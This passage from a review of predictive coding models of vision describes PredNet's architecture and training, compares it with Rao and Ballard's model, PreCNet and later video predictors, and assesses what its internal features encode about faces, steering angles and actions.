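In *A Hierarchical Predictive Coding Model of Object Recognition in Natural Images*, Spratling (2016) applied a hierarchy of such networks to handwritten digits, faces, and cars in street scenes. The network tolerated changes in position, size and lighting, partial occlusion, and variation among members of a category. The paper appeared 17 years after Rao and Ballard's, and Spratling noted that nobody had previously shown predictive coding performing the inference needed to recognise objects in natural images. The three tasks were narrow compared with those of supervised convolutional networks, which by then were sorting photographs into 1,000 categories.

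### Chalasani and Principe's deep network

Two electrical engineers at the University of Florida, Chalasani and Principe (2013), were the first to present one of these models as deep learning. In *Deep Predictive Coding Networks*, they argued that neither Rao and Ballard's model nor Friston's could extract from video a sparse representation that stays the same when an object shifts slightly, which object recognition requires. They built each layer of their own model from two kinds of representation unit, which they called states and causes.

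The states describe a small patch of video. At each frame, the network finds the states xₜ that minimise

‖yₜ − Cxₜ‖² + λ‖xₜ − Axₜ₋₁‖₁ + γ‖xₜ‖₁

Here yₜ is the patch and C holds the small pictures that reconstruct it. The matrix A predicts the present states from the previous ones, which makes the layer a linear dynamical system, as in a Kalman filter. The last two terms add up absolute values instead of squares. With squares, one change of 4 adds 16 and four changes of 1 add 4, but with absolute values both add 4. A few features can therefore jump, for example when an object enters the patch, while the rest follow the prediction. The last term keeps most of the states at zero.

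The causes pool the states of several neighbouring patches. An active cause lowers the penalty γ on a group of states that often occur together, so those states become active more easily. If the cause's input to a state rises from 0 to 2, the penalty on that state falls to 57% of its starting value. Feedback here supplies a value to subtract, as in the 1999 model, and also changes which features are more easily activated in the layer below.

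Chalasani and Principe trained the network greedily, one layer at a time. They trained the first layer on small patches, copied it to several positions, and used the resulting causes as input for training the second layer. The first layer received no top-down signal during learning. They judged that letting all the layers settle together at test time would be too slow, so the network made one downward sweep of predictions and then one upward sweep of inference.

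After the network was trained on natural video, the causes in its first layer represented groups of lines with similar positions or orientations, and those in the second represented corners and angles. Even the second layer covered only 20 by 20 pixels, about the same area as the second layer of Rao and Ballard's model.

A second experiment tested the feedback. Each frame of a small synthetic video showed two objects of the same shape bouncing around, and the network had to separate three shapes using three causes in its top layer. On 300 clean frames, the bottom-up pass alone produced three distinct clusters. Chalasani and Principe then added an average of 1.5 stray objects per frame at random positions. This made the clusters overlap, but adding feedback separated them again.

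Since the weights were the same in both conditions, the feedback must have made the difference. It is less clear whether the benefit came from the hierarchy or from memory. The feedback included a rule that kept the top layer close to its previous prediction. The true shape stayed the same for 100 frames while the stray objects changed in every frame, so averaging over time might have removed much of the noise. Chalasani and Principe presented the result as scatter plots, without an accuracy score or a comparison with another network.

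Speed remained a concern in this line of work, as the titles of *Faster Convergence in Deep-Predictive-Coding Networks to Learn Deeper Representations* (2021) and *Fast Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Videos Feature Extraction without Labels* (2024) suggest.

### Predicting the next frame without error units

Other researchers trained networks to predict without keeping the earlier architecture. Lotter and colleagues trace the idea of learning from future frames back to a 1996 paper by William Softky. Rasmus Berg Palm's 2012 master's thesis at the Technical University of Denmark introduced the "Predictive Encoder", an autoencoder trained to produce the next input. An autoencoder normally learns to reproduce its current input through a narrow middle layer. In preliminary experiments, the Predictive Encoder learned filters like those of V1 in settings where ordinary autoencoders learned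 nothing useful.

A few months before they introduced PredNet, Lotter, Kreiman and Cox tested the idea more thoroughly in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Structure using Predictive Generative Networks* (2015). In their model, a convolutional network compressed each frame, a recurrent network called an LSTM (long short-term memory) accumulated information across frames, and a third network turned the LSTM's activity into a picture of the next frame. On a standard set of videos of three balls bouncing in a box, the model's average squared error was 0.65 per frame, compared with 2.79 for the best earlier model in their comparison and 11.86 for repeating the last frame.

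The second dataset showed computer-generated faces turning at different speeds. The network received five frames and predicted the sixth. When it was trained to minimise squared error, its predictions were blurred and mostly lacked eyes and ears, because an average of several plausible faces has a lower expected error than a sharp guess that may be wrong. Lotter and colleagues therefore added an adversarial loss, which trains a second network to distinguish predicted frames from real ones and the first network to produce frames that the second classifies as real. The predicted faces became sharp but sometimes looked like a different person.

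To find out what the prediction task contributed, they trained a network with the same architecture on the same videos to reconstruct the last frame it had seen. They then fitted linear readouts to the LSTM's activity:

| What the readout estimated | Trained to predict (r²) | Trained to reconstruct (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting angle | 0.994 | 0.943 |
| Rotation speed | 0.986 | 0.927 |
| Main dimension of face shape | 0.877 | 0.834 |
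| Fourth dimension of face shape | 0.705 | 0.635 |

Prediction did slightly better on every measure, but a readout from the network with its random starting weights already reached an r² of about 0.83. In a second test, further from the training task, a linear classifier had to identify 50 new faces from still images at angles it had not trained on. The network trained to predict with squared error scored highest at every number of training views, ahead of the adversarial version, whose predictions were sharper, and four reconstruction networks.

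This is fairly clean evidence for the effect of the training objective alone, since the network had no error units and one control differed from it only in the training task. But the faces were synthetic, and Lotter and colleagues did not include a network trained on labels.

### Why the earlier networks stayed small

Models in the Rao and Ballard tradition had to run inference, often over many steps, for every input, and they worked on image patches. Connecting every pixel of a 150 by 150 image to 1,024 units takes about 23 million weights. Convolution avoids this by applying the same small filter at every position, so a 3 by 3 filter needs only nine weights per input channel, whatever the size of the image. Chalasani and Principe had copied their first layer across positions for a similar reason, and in 2015 they published a convolutional version.

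Even with convolution, a linear dynamical system is limited because it applies the same matrix A at every step, however the scene changes. An LSTM has gates that depend on the current input and control how much of the memory to keep, overwrite or pass on. Over a few frames, it can estimate how fast a particular face is turning and use that speed in the next prediction.

The training method probably mattered most. In greedy training, the first layer's features are fixed before the second layer exists, so they can't be adjusted to make the second layer work better. End-to-end backpropagation adjusts all the layers together, and the trained network then makes each prediction in a single pass, without a search. However, the weight updates are no longer local. Millidge and colleagues conclude that networks trained this way often do substantially better on hard tasks than purer predictive coding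 models.

The 2015 network used all three of these tools but did not adopt any of Rao and Ballard's architecture. PredNet, which followed six months later, was trained with the same tools, and its layers pass their errors upward.

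## How does PredNet work, and how well does it predict video?

PredNet receives a video one frame at a time and predicts each frame before it arrives. Every layer has an input Aₗ, representation units Rₗ, a prediction Âₗ of the input, and error units Eₗ, where l is the layer number, starting from 0 at the pixels. The input to layer 0 is the video frame, and the input to each higher layer comes from the errors of the layer below. For driving video, Lotter and colleagues used a four-layer network with about 6.9 million weights.

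### One frame, step by step

For each frame, the network makes one pass down through its layers and then one pass up. The downward pass updates the representation units, starting at the top:

Rₗᵗ = ConvLSTM(Eₗᵗ⁻¹, Rₗᵗ⁻¹, Upsample(Rₗ₊₁ᵗ))

Here t stands for the current frame and t − 1 for the previous one. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory is a stack of images and whose gates use convolution, so it can remember where things are. It combines the layer's errors on the previous frame, the layer's own previous activity, and the new activity of the layer above. Each layer has half the height and width of the one below, so Upsample copies each value from the layer above into a 2 by 2 block to make the sizes match. The top layer uses only the first two inputs. None of the inputs depends on frame t, so any prediction computed from Rₗᵗ is made without using that frame.

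The upward pass begins at layer 0 with the prediction:

Âₗᵗ = ReLU(Conv(Rₗᵗ))

Conv applies a set of 3 by 3 filters to the representation, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. At the pixel layer the network also caps the prediction at the highest value a pixel can have. It then compares the prediction with the input:

Eₗᵗ = [ReLU(Aₗᵗ − Âₗᵗ); ReLU(Âₗᵗ − Aₗᵗ)]

The semicolon means the network keeps both results, so each pixel value has two error units, one for inputs brighter than predicted and one for darker inputs. If the actual value is 0.8 and the prediction was 0.5, the two errors are (0.3, 0). If the prediction was 0.9, they are (0, 0.1). Rao and Ballard had suggested a similar split for the cortex.

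The errors then become the input to the next layer:

Aₗᵗ = xₜ if l = 0, and MaxPool(ReLU(Conv(Eₗ₋₁ᵗ))) if l > 0

Here xₜ is the frame. To get the input to each higher layer, the network filters the errors from the layer below and keeps only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block. For example, neighbouring filter outputs of 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0.2 become 0.3. Layer 1 compares its input with its prediction and passes the errors to layer 2, and so on up to the top layer.

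All the representation and error units start at zero, so the first prediction is the same at every position. The second is a blurry copy of the first frame, since one frame contains no information about motion. After that the predictions begin to follow the movement.

Training minimises the total activity of the error units:

L = Σₜ λₜ Σₗ (λₗ/nₗ) Σᵢ Eₗᵗ(i)

Eₗᵗ(i) is the activity of the i-th error unit in layer l, nₗ is the number of error units in that layer, and λₜ and λₗ set how much each time step and each layer count. Lotter and colleagues set λₜ to 0 for the first frame, which the network cannot predict, and to 1 for the rest. At least one of the two error units for any value is zero, so their sum is the absolute difference between the predicted and actual values. The pixel above adds 0.3 to the sum in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

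### What PredNet keeps from the 1999 model

PredNet keeps Rao and Ballard's separation of error units from representation units, the subtraction that computes the errors, and the upward flow of errors, but differs in most other ways. It learns its weights by backpropagation through time, which treats the ten frames of a training sequence as one very deep network and passes derivatives back through the frames as well as the layers. It also has no inference phase in which the activities settle. Its representation units update once per frame and rely on the ConvLSTM's memory to improve from one frame to the next.

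*Hierarchical Predictive Coding Models in a Deep-Learning Framework* (Maida and Hosseini, 2020) points out that PredNet is also wired differently from Rao and Ballard's 1999 model. In the 1999 model, predictions go down to error units and errors go up to representation units. In PredNet, the higher representation units send their activity directly to the representation units below, and the lower errors go to the next layer's error calculation. Layer 1 therefore predicts features of layer 0's errors. If layer 0 predicted a frame perfectly, layer 1 would receive the same blank input whatever the frame showed, whereas in Rao and Ballard's model, level 2 would still have level 1's activities to predict.

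Maida and Hosseini compare PredNet's layers to the terms of a Taylor series, in which each term corrects the error left by the earlier ones. They doubt that such a hierarchy would learn increasingly abstract descriptions of a scene, and they see no clear theory of why predicting an error should help reduce it.

### Which errors should count in training?

Two versions of PredNet differ in their layer weights λₗ. Both give the pixel layer a weight of 1, while L0 gives every higher layer 0 and Lall gives each one 0.1. The higher layers still learn under L0, because their activity affects the pixel prediction through the top-down connections and backpropagation follows those connections in reverse. But L0 doesn't train the higher layers' "predictions" to match their inputs.

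L0 predicted pixels better than Lall. In Lotter and colleagues' tests, Lall's squared error was 3% higher on rotating faces and 6% higher on driving video, and its frames were blurrier where the scene was hard to predict. Weighting every layer equally made predictions considerably worse. Rane, Szügyi and colleagues found the same ranking on videos of people handling objects in *PredNet and Predictive Coding* (2019).

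PredNet predicted better when it was trained to reduce only the lowest level's error. Optimisation explains this, since any weight on the higher errors makes training focus less on the pixel error that the test measures. But the result fits poorly with predictive coding, which holds that a hierarchy predicts its input well because every level reduces its own error. Maida and Hosseini suspect that the higher error calculations may not contribute significantly. If so, PredNet would effectively be an ordinary stack of ConvLSTMs trained on pixel error.

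### Driving through Los Angeles

For the main test, Lotter and colleagues trained PredNet on about 41,000 frames from KITTI, a set of videos filmed from the roof of a car in Germany. They reduced the frames to 128 by 160 pixels and tested the network on the CalTech Pedestrian dataset, filmed from a dashboard in Los Angeles. Their control was an encoder-decoder network with the same overall layout and training, except that each layer passes on its activations Aₗ, whereas PredNet passes on its errors Eₗ.

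PredNet's mean squared error was 0.00313, compared with 0.00367 for the control and 0.00795 for copying the last frame. On a scale of 256 brightness levels, PredNet was typically off by about 14 levels and copying by about 23. Copying is a strong baseline for video because most of a frame barely changes in a tenth of a second. On the structural similarity index (SSIM), which runs from −1 to 1 and matches human judgements more closely than squared error does, PredNet scored 0.884, the control 0.865 and copying 0.762.

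PredNet's predictions were more than slightly shifted copies of the last frame. When a car passed in the opposite direction, PredNet predicted where it would be next and filled in the road behind it. When the camera car turned, PredNet extended the sky and trees into the part of the view about to appear. Given frames in scrambled order, it made blurry predictions that mostly resembled the previous frame, so it must have been using motion to predict normal video.

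### Does passing errors upward help?

The control achieved almost nine-tenths of PredNet's improvement over copying the previous frame, so convolution, LSTM memory and the training task explain most of that improvement. PredNet's architecture reduced the error by a further 15%, from 0.00367 to 0.00313.

To find out why PredNet and the control performed differently, Lotter and colleagues trained a series of networks with designs intermediate between the two. They also repeated each comparison with four other randomly chosen designs, which varied the number of layers and the number and size of the filters. All the networks were trained with the pixel loss alone.

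| What each layer passes upward | Squared error, main design (× 10⁻³) | Squared error, average of five designs (× 10⁻³) | SSIM, main design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, split into positive and negative (PredNet) | 3.13 | 3.33 | 0.884 |
| Errors, not split | 3.20 | 3.37 | 0.883 |
| Errors from the pixel layer, activations above it | 3.41 | 3.61 | 0.873 |
| Activations (the control) | 3.67 | 3.91 | 0.865 |
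| Activations, split into positive and negative | 3.71 | 3.84 | 0.861 |
| Activations, with twice as many filters | 3.82 | 3.97 | 0.857 |

Passing errors from the pixel layer alone closed about half of the gap between the control and PredNet, and passing them from the higher layers closed the rest. This suggests that the higher layers' error calculations help, even though the loss did not penalize prediction errors in those layers. Splitting the errors made only a small difference, and splitting the control's activations made no consistent difference. Doubling the control's filters led to overfitting and worse predictions, so a lack of filters does not explain the gap.

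The controls are careful, and PredNet beat them in all five designs. But the full series covers only one pair of driving datasets, and it measures pixel prediction. A network could predict pixels 15% better without having more useful internal features.

### Against other video predictors in 2016

Lotter and colleagues also compared PredNet with two models other groups had published the same year. PredNet predicted small greyscale driving videos more accurately than a dynamic filter network by De Brabandere and colleagues, with a squared error of 0.00116 against 0.00171.

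PredNet did worse than a model by Finn, Goodfellow and Levine on Human3.6M, a set of videos of people carrying out everyday actions. The measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR = 10 log₁₀(M²/MSE), where M is the highest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared error. PredNet scored 38.9, the other model scored 42.1, and copying the last frame scored 32.0, with higher scores being better. The gap of 3.2 between the two models means that PredNet's squared error was roughly twice as large. The other model predicts how pixels move from the previous frame, which suits videos of a person moving in front of a still background, while PredNet has to generate every background pixel afresh. Lotter and colleagues had not adjusted PredNet's design for the new dataset, though, so some of the gap may be due to tuning.

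PredNet was also weak at predicting further ahead. To predict several frames, it treats its own prediction as the next input, which makes the pixel error zero. The part of the network that depends on errors then receives no new information, and the predictions look less and less like the real frames it learned from. Lotter and colleagues reduced the problem by training the network further on ten real frames followed by five of its own predictions. Its error then grew roughly linearly up to ten frames ahead and stayed well below the error from copying the last real frame, but the predicted frames still became blurry.

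### PreCNet and a wiring closer to 1999

PredNet's connections differ from those in Rao and Ballard's 1999 model, which might have helped or hurt its performance. Maida and Hosseini sketched a version with the original connections and noted that nobody had compared the two. In *PreCNet*, Straka, Svoboda and Hoffmann (2020) built such a network from the same parts as PredNet: convolutions, ConvLSTMs and split errors.

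In PreCNet, each higher module predicts the activity of the representation units in the module below. The higher module's signal reaches those units only as an error. For each frame, a downward pass ends with a prediction of the pixels, and an upward pass then corrects the representations using the new errors. Most representation units therefore update twice per frame, which is still far from enough for them to settle. Straka and colleagues thought that updating them until they settled would take too much computation in a deep network.

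| | Rao and Ballard | PredNet | PreCNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do higher layers predict? | Activity of the representation units below | Features of the errors below | Activity of the representation units below |
| How often do representation units update? | Until they settle | Once per frame | Usually twice per frame |
| What carries information between frames? | Nothing in the 1999 simulations | ConvLSTM memory | ConvLSTM memory |
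| How do the weights change? | Local rule | Backpropagation | Backpropagation |
| Which errors does training minimise? | Those at every level | Pixel errors only, in the best version | Pixel errors only, in the best version |

Straka and colleagues trained PreCNet on KITTI and tested it on CalTech, scoring only the prediction of the next frame after ten real ones. In this test, PredNet has a squared error of 0.00242 and an SSIM of 0.905. These figures are better than the ones above because Lotter and colleagues averaged over the second to tenth frames, when the network had seen less of the video. PreCNet did better than PredNet, with an error of 0.00205 and an SSIM of 0.929. Its error never exceeded 0.00220 across ten training runs, so luck with the starting weights does not explain the difference. Size does not explain it either, because a version of PreCNet with 0.8 million weights instead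 of 7.6 million still beat PredNet, with an error of 0.00220.

The older wiring therefore looks at least as good for this task, and probably better. Some doubt remains because Straka and colleagues took PredNet's scores from an earlier paper instead of retraining it. The double update contributed little, since the error rose only to 0.00209 when a single ConvLSTM replaced each pair that handled the downward and upward passes.

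Rane and colleagues took the success of L0 as a sign that PredNet does not implement predictive coding accurately, since an accurate version should benefit from reducing the error at every layer. But PreCNet, which follows the 1999 scheme much more closely, also worked best when training penalised only the pixel errors. PredNet's wiring is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for L0's success. A simpler explanation is that both groups trained by backpropagation and chose their settings by pixel error.

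More training data also helped. When Straka and colleagues trained PreCNet on 2 million frames from BDD100K, a driving dataset much larger than KITTI, its error fell to 0.00167. With only 41,000 BDD100K frames, the error was 0.00201, about the same as with KITTI, so the improvement came from the amount of video, not its quality. PredNet's original scores may partly reflect its small training set.

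PreCNet still had trouble predicting further ahead. Its SSIM started at 0.93, against 0.90 for PredNet, but both had fallen to 0.61 by the ninth predicted frame, and PreCNet was slightly behind by the fifteenth. RC-GAN, an adversarial network that learns to predict both forward and backward in time, scored 0.60 on the fifteenth frame, against 0.53 for PreCNet. Straka and colleagues suggest that predictive coding may be better suited to predicting the next frame than distant ones.

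### Actions, time scales and other changes

Other groups kept PredNet's general design and changed its inputs. *AFA-PredNet* (2018) adds a robot's motor command, which adjusts the top-down signal through an attention mechanism. The network can then predict different next frames for the same scene, depending on which way the robot is about to move. The same line of work led to MTA-PredNet, which Rane and colleagues describe as running different layers at different time scales. Its purpose was to make the longer predictions that a robot needs for planning.

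*Pyramidal Predictive Network* (2022) compares a new design with a retrained PredNet of the same depth and width. The new network had lower error and needed less computation on three datasets. The paper reports that on KITTI, where the scene changes a lot between frames, the retrained PredNet produced clear images that just repeated the previous frame. The repetition may reflect the retraining more than the architecture. In *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026), the standard L0 PredNet has a squared error of 0.00687 on KITTI, about a third of the 0.02122 for copying the last frame.

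### Where PredNet stands among video predictors

PredNet is no longer competitive as a video predictor, but the size of the gap depends on the test. *SimVPv2* (2022) reports an SSIM of 0.949 on the CalTech test for a convolutional network without recurrence or top-down feedback, compared with PredNet's older score of 0.905. When Tan, Li and colleagues retrained both networks in one framework for *OpenSTL* (2023), the gap shrank, with SimVPv2 scoring 0.945 and PredNet 0.929. Much of the apparent progress on this test since 2016 was therefore due to differences in training and evaluation.

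PredNet also required little computation. It needed about 43 billion operations per prediction, while PredRNN++, a recurrent network with an SSIM of 0.943, needed 1,803 billion. PredNet did worse on LPIPS, a measure meant to capture differences that people notice, on which lower scores are better. It scored 11.3, about twice SimVPv2's 5.6.

The other extreme in Tan and colleagues' results is Moving MNIST, in which two handwritten digits move around a small square. The networks received ten frames and predicted the next ten. PredNet's squared error was 161, compared with 30 for a plain ConvLSTM network. The digits are far simpler than a street in Los Angeles, so PredNet most likely failed because of the length of the forecast. *PredBench* (2024), a later benchmark of twelve prediction methods, does not include PredNet.

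The task has since changed. *HMPDM* (2026) describes a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image remains. Given two frames of driving video, the model generates the next 28 together. Because it samples one possible future, it avoids the blur that comes from averaging over several.

Later work has cast doubt on the measures by which PredNet first succeeded. *Diffusion Transformer World-Action Model for AV Scene Prediction* (2026) compares a diffusion model with a network that predicts the average outcome directly. The network's blurry averages scored better on SSIM, but the diffusion model did much better on a measure of how closely a set of predicted frames resembles real ones (0.078 against 0.375, where lower is better). Direct prediction is still faster. The one-pass predictor in *Learning Video Dynamics with Predictive Differentiable Rendering*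 (2026) runs 33 times faster than the strongest diffusion model it was compared with and has higher SSIM, though its frames are less sharp.

Researchers still use PredNet to study a network that learned by predicting. The recent paper *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* examines how sharply PredNet's internal activity changes direction as a video plays. Extra training can straighten this path, but the pixel predictions get worse. Straightening one layer raised the error on KITTI from 0.00687 to 0.00976.

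## What information do PredNet's internal features carry?

Lotter and colleagues trained PredNet to predict video partly so that it would learn representations useful for other tasks. They reasoned that a network can't predict how a scene will change without some implicit model of the objects in it and how they can move, so its representation units should hold information about those objects. Their own readout experiments support this for rotating faces and for driving, but later tests on more varied video mostly do not.

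### Rotating faces

The faces came from software that builds each one from a short list of numbers, one for each principal component of a collection of 3D scans. The first component is the direction in which the scanned faces differ most. In each ten-frame video, a new face turned at constant speed, both sideways and within the picture plane. Because the researchers generated the videos, they knew the exact component values, angles and rotation speeds that the network might have learned.

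Lotter and colleagues trained PredNet on 16,000 of these videos and then fitted linear readouts to its representation units. They estimated the sideways angle and the first component of face shape after the network had seen one frame, and the two rotation speeds after it had seen two. The trained network generally gave better estimates than the same network with its random starting weights. The gap was widest for the speed of sideways rotation, which is encouraging because estimating this speed requires comparing two frames and knowing how a face changes as it turns.

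The second test was to recognise new faces from still images at unfamiliar angles. Lotter and colleagues compared PredNet with an ordinary autoencoder and a variant of the Ladder Network, which learns to remove noise from its input and has sideways connections between its encoder and decoder. Both had the same number of layers and channels as PredNet and learned from individual frames of the same videos. PredNet's features gave higher accuracy whether the classifier had trained on one orientation per face or on 40. The setup slightly favoured the Ladder Network, because they picked its settings by classification accuracy and PredNet's by prediction error.

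Training on moving faces therefore helped PredNet recognise still ones. It is less clear whether the error units contributed, because PredNet differed from the networks it was compared with in both task and architecture. The group's 2015 network, which had no error units, also recognised new faces better than reconstruction networks did, so the prediction task might explain the whole advantage.

### Steering angles

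Lotter and colleagues tested PredNet on about seven hours of real driving video, mostly from highways, released by the company Comma.ai with recorded steering angles. They trained PredNet to predict the next frame, then fitted a linear readout of steering angle to the representation units of all its layers at the tenth frame. With 1,000 labelled examples, the readout explained 74% of the variance in steering angle. With 25,000, its squared error was 2.14, or a typical error of about 1.5 degrees. A supervised convolutional network from Comma.ai, trained on roughly 396,000 labelled frames, had a squared error of about 4, or a typical error of about 2 degrees.

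PredNet appeared to need far fewer labels partly because it received more input. It processed a sequence of frames, while the supervised network processed one frame at a time, and a turning car is easier to recognise from motion than from a still image. PredNet's estimates also improved as it received more frames. A fairer comparison would have given the supervised network the same frames.

The difference is also smaller than the label counts suggest. Over seven hours, 396,000 frames is about 16 per second, and neighbouring frames show nearly the same road at nearly the same steering angle. If the 25,000 labels were spread evenly, there would still be about one per second, enough to cover most of the situations in the videos. The test frames also came from the same drives as the training frames, so the result does not show how well the features would work on a new road. Lotter and colleagues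 set aside a continuous stretch of each video for testing and discarded only ten frames on either side of it.

The control network that passes activations upward instead of errors is a more informative comparison, because it also received a sequence of frames and had the same prediction task. With 1,000 labels, the L0 version of PredNet, trained only on pixel errors, outperformed this control by 35%. This is the best evidence in the paper that passing errors upward improves the features as well as the predictions. However, the Lall version, which also penalises errors in higher layers, did slightly worse than the control.

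On faces the ranking was reversed. Lall estimated the first component of face shape better than L0 did, and it recognised new faces better. Lotter and colleagues conclude only that the best layer weights may depend on the task. One possible explanation is that the MaxPool step makes the input to a higher layer change little when a feature moves by a pixel. Penalising errors there could push the network toward stable properties, such as the shape of a face. Steering shifts the whole scene sideways, and a network trained only on pixel errors has to predict that shift exactly. This is a guess, and one result fits it poorly. If Lall lost information about motion, its estimates of rotation speed should also have been clearly worse, but on faces the two versions differed most notably in their estimates of face shape.

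### Everyday actions

Smoothly turning faces and highway driving are unusually predictable. Rane and colleagues used a harder dataset, Something-Something, which has 220,000 crowd-sourced clips of people handling objects. Its 174 labels include "putting something on a table" and "pretending to put something on a table". In many video datasets, a single frame is enough to identify the label, as a green field is for football, but here a network has to track what happens across frames.

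Rane and colleagues trained ten versions of PredNet, with different frame rates, image sizes and numbers of layers, and examined the predictions. If nothing had moved in the previous two frames, the network copied the last frame. If something was moving smoothly, it continued the motion. Otherwise it blurred the region where the movement was. In one clip, a thumb might have moved up, down or stayed still, and a blur was the safest single prediction. The network predicted movement rather than just blurring it only when the receptive fields of its top-layer units covered the whole frame.

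PredNet copied the previous frame both at very high frame rates, where almost nothing changes between frames, and at low ones, where objects jump too far to follow. Many of the clips also contain long still stretches in which copying is the best strategy. Rane and colleagues argue that training does little to make a network learn how objects move if it can succeed by copying, so its features are unlikely to help with other tasks.

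Rane and colleagues tested the features by attaching a classifier to the top representation layer and training the network to both predict frames and name actions. The predicted action also fed back into the layers below. This network, PredNet+, named the action correctly 28.2% of the time. Random guessing would give about 0.6%, and the dataset's original baseline scored 11.5%, but the best supervised system of the time reached 51.38%. Changes to the classifier, such as removing its memory, moved the accuracy by no more than 0.6 percentage points. The researchers took this to mean that the top layer contained no more information the classifier could use.

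This disappointing score does not directly measure what PredNet learns from prediction, because the labels also shaped the features. The two tasks interfered with each other too. PredNet+ predicted frames worse than the ordinary PredNet did, and the gap was larger when training gave the labels more weight. The classifier also used only the top layer, whereas Lotter and colleagues had combined representation units from several layers. It could therefore have missed information about motion in the lower layers.

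In *Local learning is all you need*, Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026) came closer to a direct test. They trained an Lall PredNet with about 34 million weights on short natural videos, without labels, and then tried to recognise actions from its top layer. Three of their own networks, similar in size and trained on the same videos, consistently did better on two action datasets, and supervised image networks did best overall. The three networks learned largely by predicting internal features instead of pixels, but their architecture also differed from PredNet's, so the training target may not be the only reason they did better. This comparison also used only the top layer.

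### Is PredNet really predictive coding?

Rane and colleagues argue that PredNet does not fully implement predictive coding, partly because L0 succeeded. They also found that the average activity of the error units rose from lower to higher layers in every video they examined. In predictive coding, each level explains away part of the signal, so less error should remain at higher levels.

The rising errors are weaker evidence than they seem. Under L0, training does not penalise the errors in higher layers, and nothing fixes their scale. If the filters feeding a layer became ten times stronger, its input would be ten times larger, and a prediction that captured 80% of that input would leave ten times as much error as before without being any worse.

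The lowest representation layer behaved differently from the others, and Rane and colleagues suggest that the L0 loss splits the network in two. The lowest layer generates the next frame, while the rest act as a single deep network that turns pixel errors into context for it. If so, there is no reason to expect the top layer to hold the most abstract description of the scene.

Whether PredNet counts as predictive coding depends on the definition. Gütlin and colleagues list six requirements and say PredNet meets four: a repeating hierarchy, a generative model, learning driven by the mismatch between prediction and input, and separate units for predictions and errors. The two it does not meet are local learning and probabilistic predictions. Rane and colleagues interpret the requirement for error-driven learning more strictly, to mean that each layer must minimise its own error. Training with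 the Lall loss at least aims to do this, unlike training with L0. Maida and Hosseini focus on the links between neighbouring layers, which they call the Rao-Ballard protocol, and PredNet's wiring departs from it whichever loss is used. Straka and colleagues regard predictive coding as a general scheme with no single "correct" model.

The choice among these definitions does not change how much information the features carry about an action, but it does affect what a poor result implies about predictive coding. Under the stricter definitions, PredNet's weaknesses may come from where it departs from the theory.

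### Grouping objects by kind

A linear readout can recover information that has little influence on the representation as a whole. Suppose one unit's activity is 0 for objects on the left and 100 for objects on the right, while another's is 0 for cups and 1 for balls. A readout can tell cups from balls perfectly using the second unit. But the patterns for a cup and a ball on the left differ by only 1, while those for a cup on the left and a cup on the right differ by 100, so the representation as a whole groups objects by position.

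*Deep Predictive Learning in Neocortex and Pulvinar* (2020) compared the way PredNet groups objects with that of a model built to resemble the circuits linking the cortex and the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus. The study used short films of 156 moving, rotating three-dimensional objects from 20 categories, such as cars, staplers and traffic cones. The pulvinar model learned to group the objects by overall shape, for example as round or box-like, and 30 people judged the objects' similarity in much the same way.

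PredNet predicted the films more accurately than the other models in the study, but it grouped the objects less clearly than the brain-inspired model did. Its first layer differed from the higher layers, but grouping by category did not improve further across those layers. Adding the higher layers' errors to the training loss gave similar results. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had chosen PredNet's settings to bring out the categories that people used.

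PredNet's error units can't be the whole explanation either, because a more conventional network trained by backpropagation to predict the same films also failed to develop categories beyond those in its input. *Deep Predictive Learning in Neocortex and Pulvinar* suggests that there may be a trade-off between predicting exactly where every small visual feature will go and simplifying the input into categories. The brain-inspired model predicted less accurately, which fits that suggestion, but it also differed from the other networks in its learning rule and in having inhibition and two-way connections.

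### Videos with the objects removed

Even if PredNet's features contain information about objects, the network may not use it to predict. Greco and Siegel (2024), in *A spatiotemporal style transfer algorithm for dynamic visual stimulus generation*, tested this by generating a counterpart, called a metamer, for each of 100 videos of human actions. The metamers had similar colours, contrast, textures and motion to the originals but no recognisable content. When 14 people described the metamers of three other videos, they mentioned none of the objects in the originals. If PredNet relied on recognising objects, it should predict the natural videos better than their metamers.

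PredNet scored slightly higher on the metamers than on the natural videos, as measured by SSIM, the structural similarity index. The effect size, d, was 0.29 standard deviations. PredNet scored higher still on more crudely scrambled videos, which preserved the original motion less well (d = 1.25 compared with the natural videos).

Copying could explain this, because consecutive frames were more alike in both kinds of artificial video than in the natural ones. Greco and Siegel therefore used a corrected score based on one that Rane and colleagues had introduced:

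cSSIM = (1 − SSIM(previous frame, prediction)) × SSIM(actual frame, prediction)

A prediction identical to the previous frame scores zero, however close it is to the actual frame. With this correction the result reversed. PredNet did slightly better on the natural videos than on the metamers (d = 0.22), and it now did worst on the scrambled videos. Greco and Siegel still conclude that the loss of objects did not impair PredNet's predictions, and that the quality of the predictions reflected how similar consecutive frames were.

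The corrected score can't settle the matter, because it also depends on how much the video changes. Suppose a network predicts every frame perfectly. If consecutive frames have an SSIM of 0.8, as they might in a natural video, its cSSIM is (1 − 0.8) × 1 = 0.2. If they have an SSIM of 0.9, as they might in a metamer, its cSSIM is only 0.1, so the network would seem to do twice as well on the natural video. A bad prediction, with an SSIM of just 0.5 to both the previous frame and the actual one, would score higher than the perfect prediction in either video, at (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.25. A better comparison would use pairs of natural and artificial videos in which consecutive frames are equally alike.

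Removing the objects made at most a small difference. If recognising people and things were central to PredNet's predictions, both scores should have fallen sharply. However, Greco and Siegel tested an L0 version trained on driving videos. It had little chance to learn how people move when they dance or cook, so the scores of a PredNet trained on human actions might fall more when the objects are removed. Greco and Siegel suspect that training only on pixel errors contributed to the result.

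### What next-frame pixel error rewards

These results are easier to reconcile given what determines the next frame. In the face videos, the next frame depends on the face's shape, its angle and its two rotation speeds, so a network that predicts well needs most of what Lotter and colleagues decoded. Even identity matters, because a face's shape determines what comes into view as it turns. On the highway, steering moves the image of everything outside the car, so a network that ignored steering would be wrong across most of the frame.

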